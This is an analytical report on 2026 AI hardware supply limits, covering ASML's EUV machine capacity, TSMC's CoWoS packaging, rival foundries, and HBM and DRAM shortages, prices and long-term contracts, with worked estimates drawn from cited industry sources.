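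ASML depends on specialized suppliers and cannot expand faster than they do. Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that produce the light. In June, Wei said that TSMC could not get enough equipment for advanced chips and that the equipment makers blamed component shortages (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Wei did not name the equipment makers, so it is unclear whether they included ASML.

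ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Together, these increases would put capacity in 2028 about 69% above the 2026 level. In October, however, ASML said its planned capacity would not meet demand in either year. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company is looking into a further expansion. Some customers already want to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

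Money is not the obvious obstacle here. ASML earned almost €5 billion in the third quarter, up from €2.9 billion in the second.

TSMC sounded less worried than its supplier. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it works with equipment makers well in advance. In October he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply but gave the same reason for confidence. Both companies could be right, since a very large customer that orders early may get its machines on time while others wait. TSMC is also short of cleanrooms, so it could not yet use many more machines.

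### Could EUV machines cap AI computing?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that EUV machines will become the bottleneck for AI later in the decade. According to a participant in a SemiWiki forum discussion, Patel calculates that the machines will limit AI computing to about 200 gigawatts in 2030. (The industry often measures computing capacity by the electricity it uses.) He assumes that each machine exposes 75 wafers an hour.

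To see how many machines a gigawatt of chips would need, start with the number of exposures that one machine can make in a year. If it runs 90% of the time, that is:

75 wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures

A summary of the podcast in the same discussion puts the number of lithography steps for a gigawatt of chips in the millions. If it takes 2 million EUV exposures, counting every layer of every wafer, a gigawatt would need 3.4 machines working for a year, and 200 gigawatts would need about 680. The 2 million and the 90% are illustrative values, not Patel's own.

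ASML would take 14 years to build 680 EUV machines at its 2025 rate of 48 a year. If it makes 48 again in 2026, increases output by 30% in each of the next two years and then holds steady, it would build about 350 from 2026 to 2030. The rest would have to come from machines already in use, many of which print memory and phone chips. On these numbers, the supply of EUV machines could plausibly become a limit.

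The weakest part of the calculation is the speed of the machines. ASML rates two recent models at roughly 165 and 220 wafers an hour, two to three times Patel's figure. The forum participant notes that these speeds would raise the limit to 400–500 gigawatts. But ASML's ratings assume a fairly low dose of light, and machines run slower when a fab uses a higher dose to print fine patterns reliably. The true speed is probably between Patel's figure and ASML's, but it is hard to be more precise without knowing the doses TSMC uses.

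Chipmakers can also use less EUV. TSMC's revised version of N3 has far fewer EUV layers than the first, mainly to cut costs. A severe shortage of machines would be a stronger reason to cut layers again. Newer AI chips also do more arithmetic per watt, so 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030 would provide much more computing power than 200 gigawatts of today's chips.

Even the lower limit of 200 gigawatts is enough for about 200 million chips, assuming about 1,000 watts per chip and ignoring cooling and other equipment. That is about ten times as many as the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025. The case that EUV machines will slow the growth of AI computing, based on ASML's own warning about 2027 and 2028, is stronger than the case that growth will stop at Patel's 200 gigawatts.

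### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel, TSMC's only competitors in advanced chips, have some capacity to offer. Intel's newest fab in Arizona can start over 520,000 wafers a year, more than the number of N3 wafers the phone industry is expected to use in 2026. But Intel needs much of this capacity for its own processors.

Samsung and Intel are both trying to win customers from TSMC, and Intel also has the support of the US government. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, although Tesla is also using TSMC to make them. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung's foundry has entered Nvidia's data-center supply chain too. Intel, however, still buys advanced chips from TSMC. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June that this would continue and called Intel a "big, top customer" of TSMC, according to the *Taipei Times*.

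Foundries rarely publish their yields, so outsiders cannot easily compare them. Defects do the most harm to large AI dies. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, the share of good dies is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a phone chip of 1 square centimeter has a yield of 90%, and an AI die of 8 square centimeters has a yield of 45%. At a foundry with twice as many defects, the phone chip's yield falls to 82% and the AI die's to 20%. Designers can reduce the losses by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones. Still, a foundry with a somewhat worse process could be a reasonable choice for phone chips but very expensive for large AI chips.

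Wei called Samsung's aim of catching up within ten years a "pipe dream" and told reporters that Samsung had set the same goal 20 years earlier. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Tesla's orders suggest that at least one demanding customer takes Samsung more seriously than he does, but also that it wants TSMC as a backup.

Moving an existing chip design to another foundry would take too long to help with the present shortage, because engineers have to redo the layout for the new foundry's process. If that took a year, about the minimum for a new AI chip, a company that started in December 2026 could order production wafers in December 2027. Fabrication and packaging would take roughly another six months, so the first chips would ship in mid-2028, when TSMC's new N3 fabs should also be increasing output. A designer therefore has more reason to choose Samsung or Intel for a future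 generation than to move a current one.

Intel and Samsung may help AI sooner by making other kinds of chips. If Intel makes more server processors in its own fabs, or a phone maker moves a future chip to Samsung, TSMC has more wafers for AI companies. Smaller dies are also easier to make at a good yield.

Elon Musk's Terafab project, which aims to make chips for Tesla and SpaceX, could add another source of wafers. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, and 张 quotes Wei as insisting that TSMC would have to run the fab. A shortage of EUV machines would affect both Terafab and the established rivals, since they would all have to buy the machines from ASML.

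## Packaging processors and memory together

The processor dies and memory stacks of an AI chip come from different factories, and the package has to connect them with thousands of wires. Each HBM stack on a B300 has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 on an ordinary desktop memory module. The B300 has eight stacks, for a total of 8,192 data connections.

Conventional packaging puts dies directly on a substrate of layered copper and plastic. The substrate's connection points are typically about 0.13 millimeters apart. On a CoWoS interposer they are about 0.04 millimeters apart, so roughly ten times as many fit into the same area. A designer could spread the connections out and put the memory farther away, but longer wires use more power and carry data more slowly.

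### How CoWoS works

Chip-on-wafer-on-substrate is named for the order of its steps. TSMC first turns a blank silicon wafer into a sheet of interposers. It etches tiny holes in the wafer, fills them with copper to make vertical connections, and prints fine wiring on top. This wiring is still much coarser than the circuits in a processor, so making it does not require the newest machines.

Next, TSMC places the tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer and solders them to it with thousands of microscopic bumps. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, and cuts the wafer into units. Finally, it mounts each unit on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board.

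Blackwell chips use a newer version of CoWoS in which most of the interposer is a cheaper molded material, with small pieces of silicon only where dies need dense wiring between them. This lets TSMC build larger packages without making a very large, flawless piece of silicon.

When analysts quote CoWoS capacity in wafers, they mean the wafers that carry the interposers. The processors come from separate wafers.

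### Larger packages, fewer chips

TSMC measures its packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, 858 square millimeters. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages in volume, and that 98–99% of them work. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks.

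Few packages of that size fit on a round wafer. The comparison below assumes that both packages are square and that the smaller one holds four processor dies. The figure of four is invented but proportionate.

| | 5.5 reticles | 14 reticles |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one package | 4,719 mm² | 12,012 mm² |
| Whole packages per wafer | 10 | 3 |
| Processor dies per wafer | 40 | 30 |

If TSMC doubled its capacity from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers a month and moved entirely from the smaller package to the larger one, its output would fall from 1.3 million chips a month to 780,000. Those chips would contain 7.8 million processor dies, up from 5.2 million, so computing capacity would grow by about 50% rather than 100%. In practice TSMC will make a mix of sizes and the effect will be milder, but growth in CoWoS wafers still overstates growth in computing capacity whenever packages are getting larger.

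The wafer holds fewer dies in this example because large squares leave a lot of unused space around the edge of a circle. TSMC is developing CoPoS, a method that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. The company aims to start pilot production in mid-2027, and full production is likely in 2028 or 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

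### How fast capacity has grown

The figures below are all outside estimates.

| | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

The 2026 range comes from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, via TrendForce. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the 2027 number to "market chatter".

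Both figures pass some simple checks. TrendForce itself expects TSMC to expand capacity by more than 60% by 2027, and a 60% increase from 130,000 would bring it to 208,000. TSMC said in May that its capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At exactly 80% a year, capacity would reach 200,000 in 2027 if it started at about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given the estimate for the end of 2023. However, the estimates may rely on the same few supply-chain sources, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

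The 2028 figure has much weaker support because it comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

Earlier forecasts were too low. In mid-2025 the trade outlet DIGITIMES expected TSMC's packaging capacity to reach only 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and thought a shortage that year was fairly unlikely. TSMC has probably built about 50% more capacity than that, and customers still want more.

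### Has the shortage eased?

By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming less scarce. But in April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described a continuing shortage that had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and other materials. TrendForce expected only slight relief by 2027.

In June, institutional investors quoted by *Economic Daily News* expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of the year. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (techsoda) credits these figures to TrendForce's own tracking, but TrendForce was only passing on the investors' view. The same month, *AI hands foundries pricing power* (Chen, 2026) predicted a prolonged shortage of both CoWoS and HBM.

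Two TSMC executives described the packaging shortage differently within a month. In July, Wei said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's transcript. In August, Jun He, the vice president in charge of advanced packaging, said that TSMC had not fully met demand but was getting "very close", as TrendForce reported. Wei had reason to emphasize the shortage because he was explaining why he did not mind customers using Intel's packaging, while Jun He was presenting his own division's progress and had reason to play it down.

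The two statements are compatible if the investors' estimate is roughly right, because a shortage can halve and still hold customers back. If TSMC makes 130,000 wafers a month and leaves 10% of demand unmet, customers are short about 14,000 wafers a month, about equal to TSMC's entire monthly capacity at the end of 2023.

Reports then emerged in October that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by as much as 20%. TSMC had not confirmed them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A seller with idle packaging lines would struggle to charge more, so the reports are some evidence of continuing scarcity. But TSMC's costs are also rising. Larger packages with more memory take longer to process and test, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026).

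A 20% increase in packaging prices would probably not deter many buyers. By Epoch AI's estimates, packaging made up about 16% of what the four large American designers spent on components in 2025, so the increase would raise their total component costs by about 3%.

Packaging was probably still short in late 2026, but much less so than in early 2025. It is less clear that more packaging would have produced many more chips.

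### Why TSMC does not build ahead of its wafers

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 suggest that a CoWoS line needs roughly 0.7 processor wafers for each CoWoS wafer. TSMC had capacity for about 630,000 CoWoS wafers that year, and the four designers used about 550,000 of them, together with roughly 400,000 processor wafers.

If the ratio of processor wafers to CoWoS wafers stays the same, 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month would need about 145,000 processor wafers. TSMC's entire N3 output at the end of 2025 was about 133,000 wafers a month, and phones and computers used much of it. Some AI chips will still use older processes, and the ratio will change with new designs, but TSMC could still easily end up with more packaging capacity than it has processors to package.

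TSMC has little reason to take that risk, because its main business is selling wafers. Packaging brought in slightly more than 10% of its revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and TrendForce reports that packaging's profit margins are below the company's average.

TSMC can also add packaging capacity faster than N3 wafer capacity, at least where it already has a building. CoWoS does not need EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each. In July, Chen put the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, and said that TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among suppliers. Machines ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 or later, and TSMC would then have to install and test them. HardverFokusz.hu reports a wait of six to eight months, but says a new packaging plant takes three years to reach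 full output.

Packaging could therefore limit supply again. TSMC's new N3 fabs start production in 2027 and 2028, and it had to begin any new packaging plants for those wafers well before then. It also needs more substrates. TrendForce reports that He named memory and ABF, an insulating film used in substrates, as the coming bottlenecks. Buying from more suppliers helps, but their materials bend and expand differently when heated, which makes large packages harder to build.

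### Intel and the outside packagers

By December 2025, Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to Chen and Chen in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. This gives Google, Amazon and the other designers a strong reason to seek packaging elsewhere.

Some of the work goes to companies that specialize in packaging, such as Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects their industry to grow by 15% in 2026, and says ASE is gaining from both TSMC's shortfall and the work TSMC hands out. *Economic Daily News* expected outside packagers to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the whole industry close to 200,000. (This is a different figure from the 200,000 that TSMC alone may reach in 2027.)

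Intel offers a different technology called EMIB, which replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate under the edges where two dies meet. A newer version, EMIB-T, also carries power up through the bridges. Intel says that EMIB-T already supports packages larger than six reticles and will exceed 12 by 2028. 张 quotes Wei as saying in October that he believed only TSMC had five-reticle packages in volume production. Both claims can be true, because Intel is describing what its technology allows rather than what is in volume production.

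TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) lists Google, Amazon and Nvidia as possible EMIB customers, citing rumors on the technology site Wccftech. The rumored products include Nvidia's future Feynman chip, which TrendForce elsewhere expects to be the first to use TSMC's CoPoS. Nvidia may be considering both technologies, or one of the reports may be wrong.

Wei said he hoped EMIB would succeed because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. A Google TPU in an Intel package would still contain processor dies from TSMC, so EMIB could relieve the shortage of packaging but not the shortage of N3 wafers. Switching to EMIB would also take time, since engineers have to arrange a chip's connections to suit one packaging method.

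### Can chips made in Arizona stay in the United States?

Blackwell dies made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and I-Connect007 counts Intel's American factories as an advantage in attracting customers. But Intel cannot simply take over packaging for a chip that Nvidia designed for CoWoS.

TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to start making N3 wafers several months before Amkor's nearby plant starts packaging, so the first of those wafers will probably go to Taiwan for packaging too. TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona in July, partly for packaging, but Wei told analysts that he had no firm schedule.

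GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, will also make interposers for TSMC in New York under a five-year, $2 billion agreement, and expects to start increasing production in the first half of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). The agreement averages $400 million a year, about 5% of what the four large designers spent on CoWoS in 2025.

If all these projects finish on time, an American plant could package a processor made in Arizona on an interposer made in New York in 2028. Most of the substrates would still come from Asia, as would the HBM unless memory makers had also started production in the United States.

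## Memory chips

To generate each token, a language model must read its weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and the stored results from the conversation so far. A processor die can hold only a tiny fraction of this data, so the processor fetches nearly all of it from memory for every token.

Suppose a model reads 100 gigabytes of weights for each token. A B300 can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second from its HBM, so it could generate about 80 tokens a second. A desktop computer reads roughly 100 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory, so it would generate about one token a second.

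A chip with more memory can also serve more users or handle longer tasks. AI companies serve many users on the same chip, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. But each conversation needs its own stored context. If that takes up 10 gigabytes, a B300 has room for the weights and 18 conversations, while a chip with 192 gigabytes has room for the weights and only nine. The difference is smaller in large systems, which spread one copy of the weights across many chips.

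Chip designers have therefore added memory quickly. Nvidia's H200 had 141 gigabytes, the first Blackwell chips had 192 and the B300 has 288. Rubin also has 288, but uses HBM4, a faster generation of memory. AMD is increasing memory by 50% from its MI350 to its MI400, according to Chiam and colleagues, and new Google and Amazon chips use stacks of 12 DRAM dies instead of eight.

It is less clear how much memory Nvidia's 2027 processors will have. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, due that year, to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin, or more than 1,000 gigabytes. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 384 gigabytes for a next-generation Nvidia processor in 2027. The two figures may count different units, or Nvidia may have changed its plans. One chip at the higher figure would use as much memory as about three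 at the lower.

### How manufacturers make HBM

Memory makers produce the DRAM dies for HBM much like ordinary DRAM, but they also etch thousands of narrow holes in each die and fill them with copper. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry data up and down the finished stack of dies. They take up space that could have held memory, so an HBM die holds fewer bits than an ordinary die of the same size.

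The manufacturer next thins the wafer, which starts out about 775 micrometers thick. It attaches the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds away the back until the copper shows and the silicon is thinner than a human hair. A complete HBM4 stack, with 12 memory dies and a base die, is no taller than one unthinned wafer. Dies this thin bend and crack easily.

The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies and stacks 8 or 12 working ones on a base die, joining them with tiny solder bumps. The base die passes data between the memory and the processor. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as earlier generations, and needs a more advanced base die. SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes them in its own foundry. Micron and Nvidia are working on a custom version of HBM4E, the next generation, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*, a Chinese account of Micron's September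 earnings call.

Before buying memory stacks in volume, a chip designer tests whether they run fast enough, stay cool enough and work reliably inside its own package. This can take many months. Samsung finished developing its 12-layer HBM3E in early 2024, but Nvidia reportedly did not approve it until September 2025.

Some dies fail at every stage, and stacking multiplies the losses. If each layer has a 99% chance of joining correctly, the share of 12-layer stacks that work is:

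0.99^12 ≈ 89%

At 98% per layer, it falls to 78%. One bad join can ruin a whole stack, including the good dies in it.

A stack can also work but be too slow. Chiam and colleagues wrote that Nvidia wanted each HBM4 connection to carry about 11 gigabits a second, which memory makers found hard to achieve at acceptable yields. Micron was behind its two rivals at the time. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that by October SK Hynix said its HBM4 yield had beaten its plan and that it had raised the target. 董, in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, mentions press reports that Nvidia had quietly lowered its speed requirement. If so, memory makers can now sell stacks that Nvidia would once have rejected, and some of the improvement in supply comes from a lower standard.

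### Three wafers for the memory of one

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. They expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with HBM4E.

Suppose memory makers have 100 wafers, each of which can hold three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM. If they use 20 wafers for HBM, they get 20 units of HBM and 240 units of ordinary DRAM. HBM takes 20% of the wafers but supplies about 8% of the memory, and the total is 13% lower than if every wafer had gone to ordinary DRAM. If each wafer could hold four units of ordinary DRAM instead of three, HBM's share of the memory would be about 6%.

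The real numbers are probably close to this example. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up roughly 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. Supplying it would take about 22% of the industry's wafers at a ratio of three to one, and about 28% at four to one. This HBM, about 4.3 billion gigabytes, would be enough for 15 million chips with 288 gigabytes each.

The same ratio limits how much AI companies gain when people buy fewer phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. If memory makers used the same wafers for HBM, they would get only a third as much memory, or about 27% of HBM demand, and 20% if the ratio were four to one. A 10% fall in sales, closer to what Chiam and colleagues expected, would provide about 11% of HBM demand at best. Memory makers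 would also need more thinning and stacking equipment to produce the extra HBM.

Memory makers used to increase supply mainly by fitting more bits on each wafer. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) report in *Memory Mania* that this has become much harder. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electrical charge, and the cells are now so small that each holds only tens of thousands of electrons. Density roughly doubled over the past decade, whereas it rose about a hundredfold per decade when progress was fastest. Changing to a newer process still helps. Samsung's latest gets about 70% more bits from a wafer than its process two generations earlier, once yields are equal. But a production line usually loses output during the changeover, and increasing supply further requires new fabs.

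### When ordinary DRAM became the better business

HBM used to have higher profit margins than ordinary DRAM, which gave memory makers a reason to switch wafers to it. That incentive weakened in 2026 because suppliers had already agreed HBM prices for the year, while ordinary DRAM prices kept climbing. By March, Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM were close to those on HBM or higher.

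The gap then grew. DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and press reports pointed to a further rise of about 20% in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, those increases would triple the price in nine months.

Even memory for personal computers became extremely profitable. Micron's margin on consumer memory was 88% (Tom's Hardware, *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*), while its gross margin as a whole was 87% (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). The company's client business was its only unit to ship less memory that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware.

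A memory maker that uses three or four times as much silicon per bit for HBM as for ordinary DRAM must charge three or four times as much per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. Stacking and testing cost extra. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If HBM4 uses four times as much silicon per bit, ordinary DRAM would earn the same revenue per wafer at $0.75 to $1.38 per gigabit. At TrendForce's prices, the 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in a Rubin GPU would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

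AI chip designers have had to pay more to keep their supply. TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise 121% in 2027 (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). Part of that increase comes from customers switching to the more expensive HBM4, so the price of any one product will rise by less. SK Hynix has settled its 2027 prices and volumes with major customers and expects the difference in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). In September, Micron also spoke of a narrowing gap, which suggests that HBM was still less profitable than ordinary DRAM.

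Memory makers kept making HBM when it paid less. Micron's HBM revenue grew faster than its total revenue in the quarter that ended in early September, and SK Hynix is bringing a new plant in Cheongju to full capacity by the end of the year, largely to make more HBM4. But memory makers have also been moving their best production lines to ordinary server memory, which the same cloud companies want, so the two products now compete for wafers.

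### How much of the spending is just higher prices

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects their total spending to grow by 50% in 2027. If both forecasts were right, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9%.

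That is hard to believe, because SK Hynix expects the electricity that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, and those companies will want to fill their data centers. The 68% figure is probably too high, but even the 2026 estimate means much of the growth in capital spending has paid for higher memory prices rather than more computing capacity.

Some of the shortage may be deliberate. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) attributes it partly to restraint by memory makers, who remember earlier gluts and would rather sell fewer bits at a high price. SK Hynix plans to put up new fab buildings early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines according to demand, though it also says its capital spending will rise considerably in 2027. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second half, with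 most of the increase going into buildings. Its first new fab in Idaho should start producing wafers in mid-2027. Given this investment, restraint probably affects how quickly the companies fill new fabs more than whether they build them.

### Prices and contracts in late 2026

DRAM industry revenue exceeded $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% from the second, according to TrendForce figures in 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). SK Hynix's operating profit that quarter was $62.8 billion, or 80% of its revenue (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026).

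Prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to increase by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, or 15–20% with HBM included. It forecasts increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, slowing to 0–5% by the third. Compounded, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of that year than a year earlier.

Nearly half of all memory purchases now fall under long-term agreements with price ceilings, so contract prices can no longer rise as fast as demand might push them. Slower price growth therefore does not mean that memory is easier to get. The main terms suppliers have disclosed for these agreements are as follows.

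| | HBM for 2027 | Long-term agreements | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Prices and volumes settled with major customers | 14 customers, over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Usually five years, agreed price range, deposits |
| Samsung | Sold out | – | – |
| Micron | Most of it under agreement | 26 agreements, over 35% of expected revenue through 2030 | Mostly price floors and ceilings, $32 billion in customer commitments |

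Micron's agreements are "take-or-pay", so customers have to pay for the memory even if they don't end up needing it. About three-quarters of the expected revenue has a defined pricing framework, and the parties will periodically negotiate the rest at market prices. Most of the $32 billion is in cash deposits. Customers have already committed to more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027, and some agreements extend to 2031.

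SK Hynix claims to be "effectively sold out" through 2029, but its contracts cover a little over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026). The company also counts volume it expects to sell based on purchasing plans that customers have shown it, and customers could still change those plans. SK Hynix wants to keep the uncontracted part flexible to respond to the market.

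SK Hynix's head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply. Some of this demand may not be real, because a customer afraid of running short can ask all three manufacturers for the same memory. Patel and colleagues describe widespread double and triple ordering during the pandemic. Deposits and take-or-pay terms make duplicate orders expensive, so signed contracts are better evidence of demand than requests.

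Buyers without contracts may face a much worse shortage than the industry totals indicate. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Yet SK Hynix, one of the largest producers, expects to ship roughly 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third, and total output can hardly fall by a third or more while it grows this quickly. Han's sources may be describing the supply left for smaller buyers after the large contracts are filled, which would make the two reports compatible.

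### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

In October 2025, OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK that seemed to give it a large share of the world's memory. The two companies planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month" (OpenAI, 2025), which Tom's Hardware estimated might be about 40% of global DRAM output.

At that ratio, the world was producing about 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month. If HBM takes 22% of them, as estimated above, it uses about 500,000. OpenAI's target was therefore nearly twice what the whole industry probably uses for HBM, although the target also included ordinary DRAM.

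The agreements did not oblige OpenAI to buy that much. DIGITIMES described the document as a letter of intent, and Jie writes that the 900,000 wafers were a production target, not a binding order. Some later accounts make the commitment sound firmer than it was. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, for example, says OpenAI had reportedly "secured agreements" for up to 900,000 wafers a month.

A year later, OpenAI was still looking for memory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, flew to South Korea at the end of October 2026 with the company's vice president of hardware. He met about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of the chip business, and had lunch with the chairman of SK Group. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more*, Samsung presented the meeting as a seminar on using AI, and nobody announced a new supply agreement. OpenAI may still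 get memory under undisclosed contracts or through the companies that build its data centers, but there is no public sign that the target of 900,000 wafers ever became an order.

The announcement may have affected the market anyway. The possibility that one customer would take 40% of supply gave other buyers a good reason to sign long contracts of their own. This effect is difficult to separate from that of real AI demand, which was growing quickly at the same time.

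### Phones, computers, cars and small buyers

One CSIS article puts data centers' share of the world's memory output in 2026 at roughly 70%, and another puts it at 50–70%. HBM is only a small part of this in bits. Servers also need a large and growing amount of ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor in a Rubin rack comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. A rack with 36 of these processors has about 55,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM and about 21,000 gigabytes of HBM. The HBM still takes up more wafer area, but data centers' demand for both leaves less memory for phone makers.

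Smartphone production is shrinking as manufacturers use up the memory they bought at lower prices, according to TrendForce research reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Computer makers are buying early because they expect less supply in 2027. Some are considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, to reduce costs, but memory makers are phasing it out.

Micron told investors in September that unit sales of PCs and phones might each fall by a double-digit percentage in 2026. It still expected revenue from both markets to grow, because buyers of expensive devices continue to want more memory. The effect is greatest on cheap devices. According to CSIS, DRAM can make up 30% of the cost of a phone's or laptop's components, so another doubling of memory prices would raise that cost by up to 30%. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15–20% going into 2026, and Apple also blamed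 memory costs when it raised prices in June. Best Buy reported that customers were buying laptops despite the increases, but Micron's forecast suggests this was not true of the whole market.

Carmakers use much less memory but cannot easily change suppliers, because testing and approving each part takes a long time. The Swedish company Ericsson says the shortage has raised the cost of its mobile-network base stations. In June, associations representing carmakers, medical device manufacturers, retailers and other industries asked the US government for help.

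Universities and small companies lack the money for deposits and buy too little to interest a memory maker in a five-year contract. CSIS expects them to pay more for memory and to have less access to computing. Smaller AI developers could face the same problems, although those that rent their chips from large cloud companies would benefit indirectly from those companies' contracts.

### Ways to use less memory

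Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. In 2022, Elias Frantar and colleagues compressed a model with 175 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 3 or 4 and lost very little accuracy. That reduced the memory for the weights by 75–81%.

The memory needed to store context can also be reduced. In 2023, Woosuk Kwon and colleagues found that existing software used only 20–38% of the memory it reserved for context, and they wrote a program that wasted less than 4%. In 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that a new way of storing context in its V2 model took 93% less memory than the method in its earlier 67-billion-parameter model. V2 could also generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens per second.

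These savings are large, but companies have used such methods for years, and the 2026 shortage developed anyway. A lab can also use the memory it saves to serve more users or run agents on longer tasks, so its demand will not necessarily fall.

Companies can also move data to cheaper memory when the processor does not need it immediately. If an agent has to wait ten minutes for a program to finish, the server can copy the agent's context from HBM to ordinary DRAM or flash storage and bring it back later. Flash is far too slow to read for every token, but copying the context back is often quicker than recomputing it.

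Micron says this use is expanding the market for flash drives. Its revenue from data-center drives reached almost $10 billion in the quarter to early September, more than ten times as much as a year earlier, though some of that growth came from drives that replaced older hard disks. SK Hynix is also developing products for stored context. But flash is getting more expensive too, and TrendForce expects contract prices to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter. The drives are meant to ease the DRAM shortage, but many of them contain DRAM themselves and so add slightly to demand for it.

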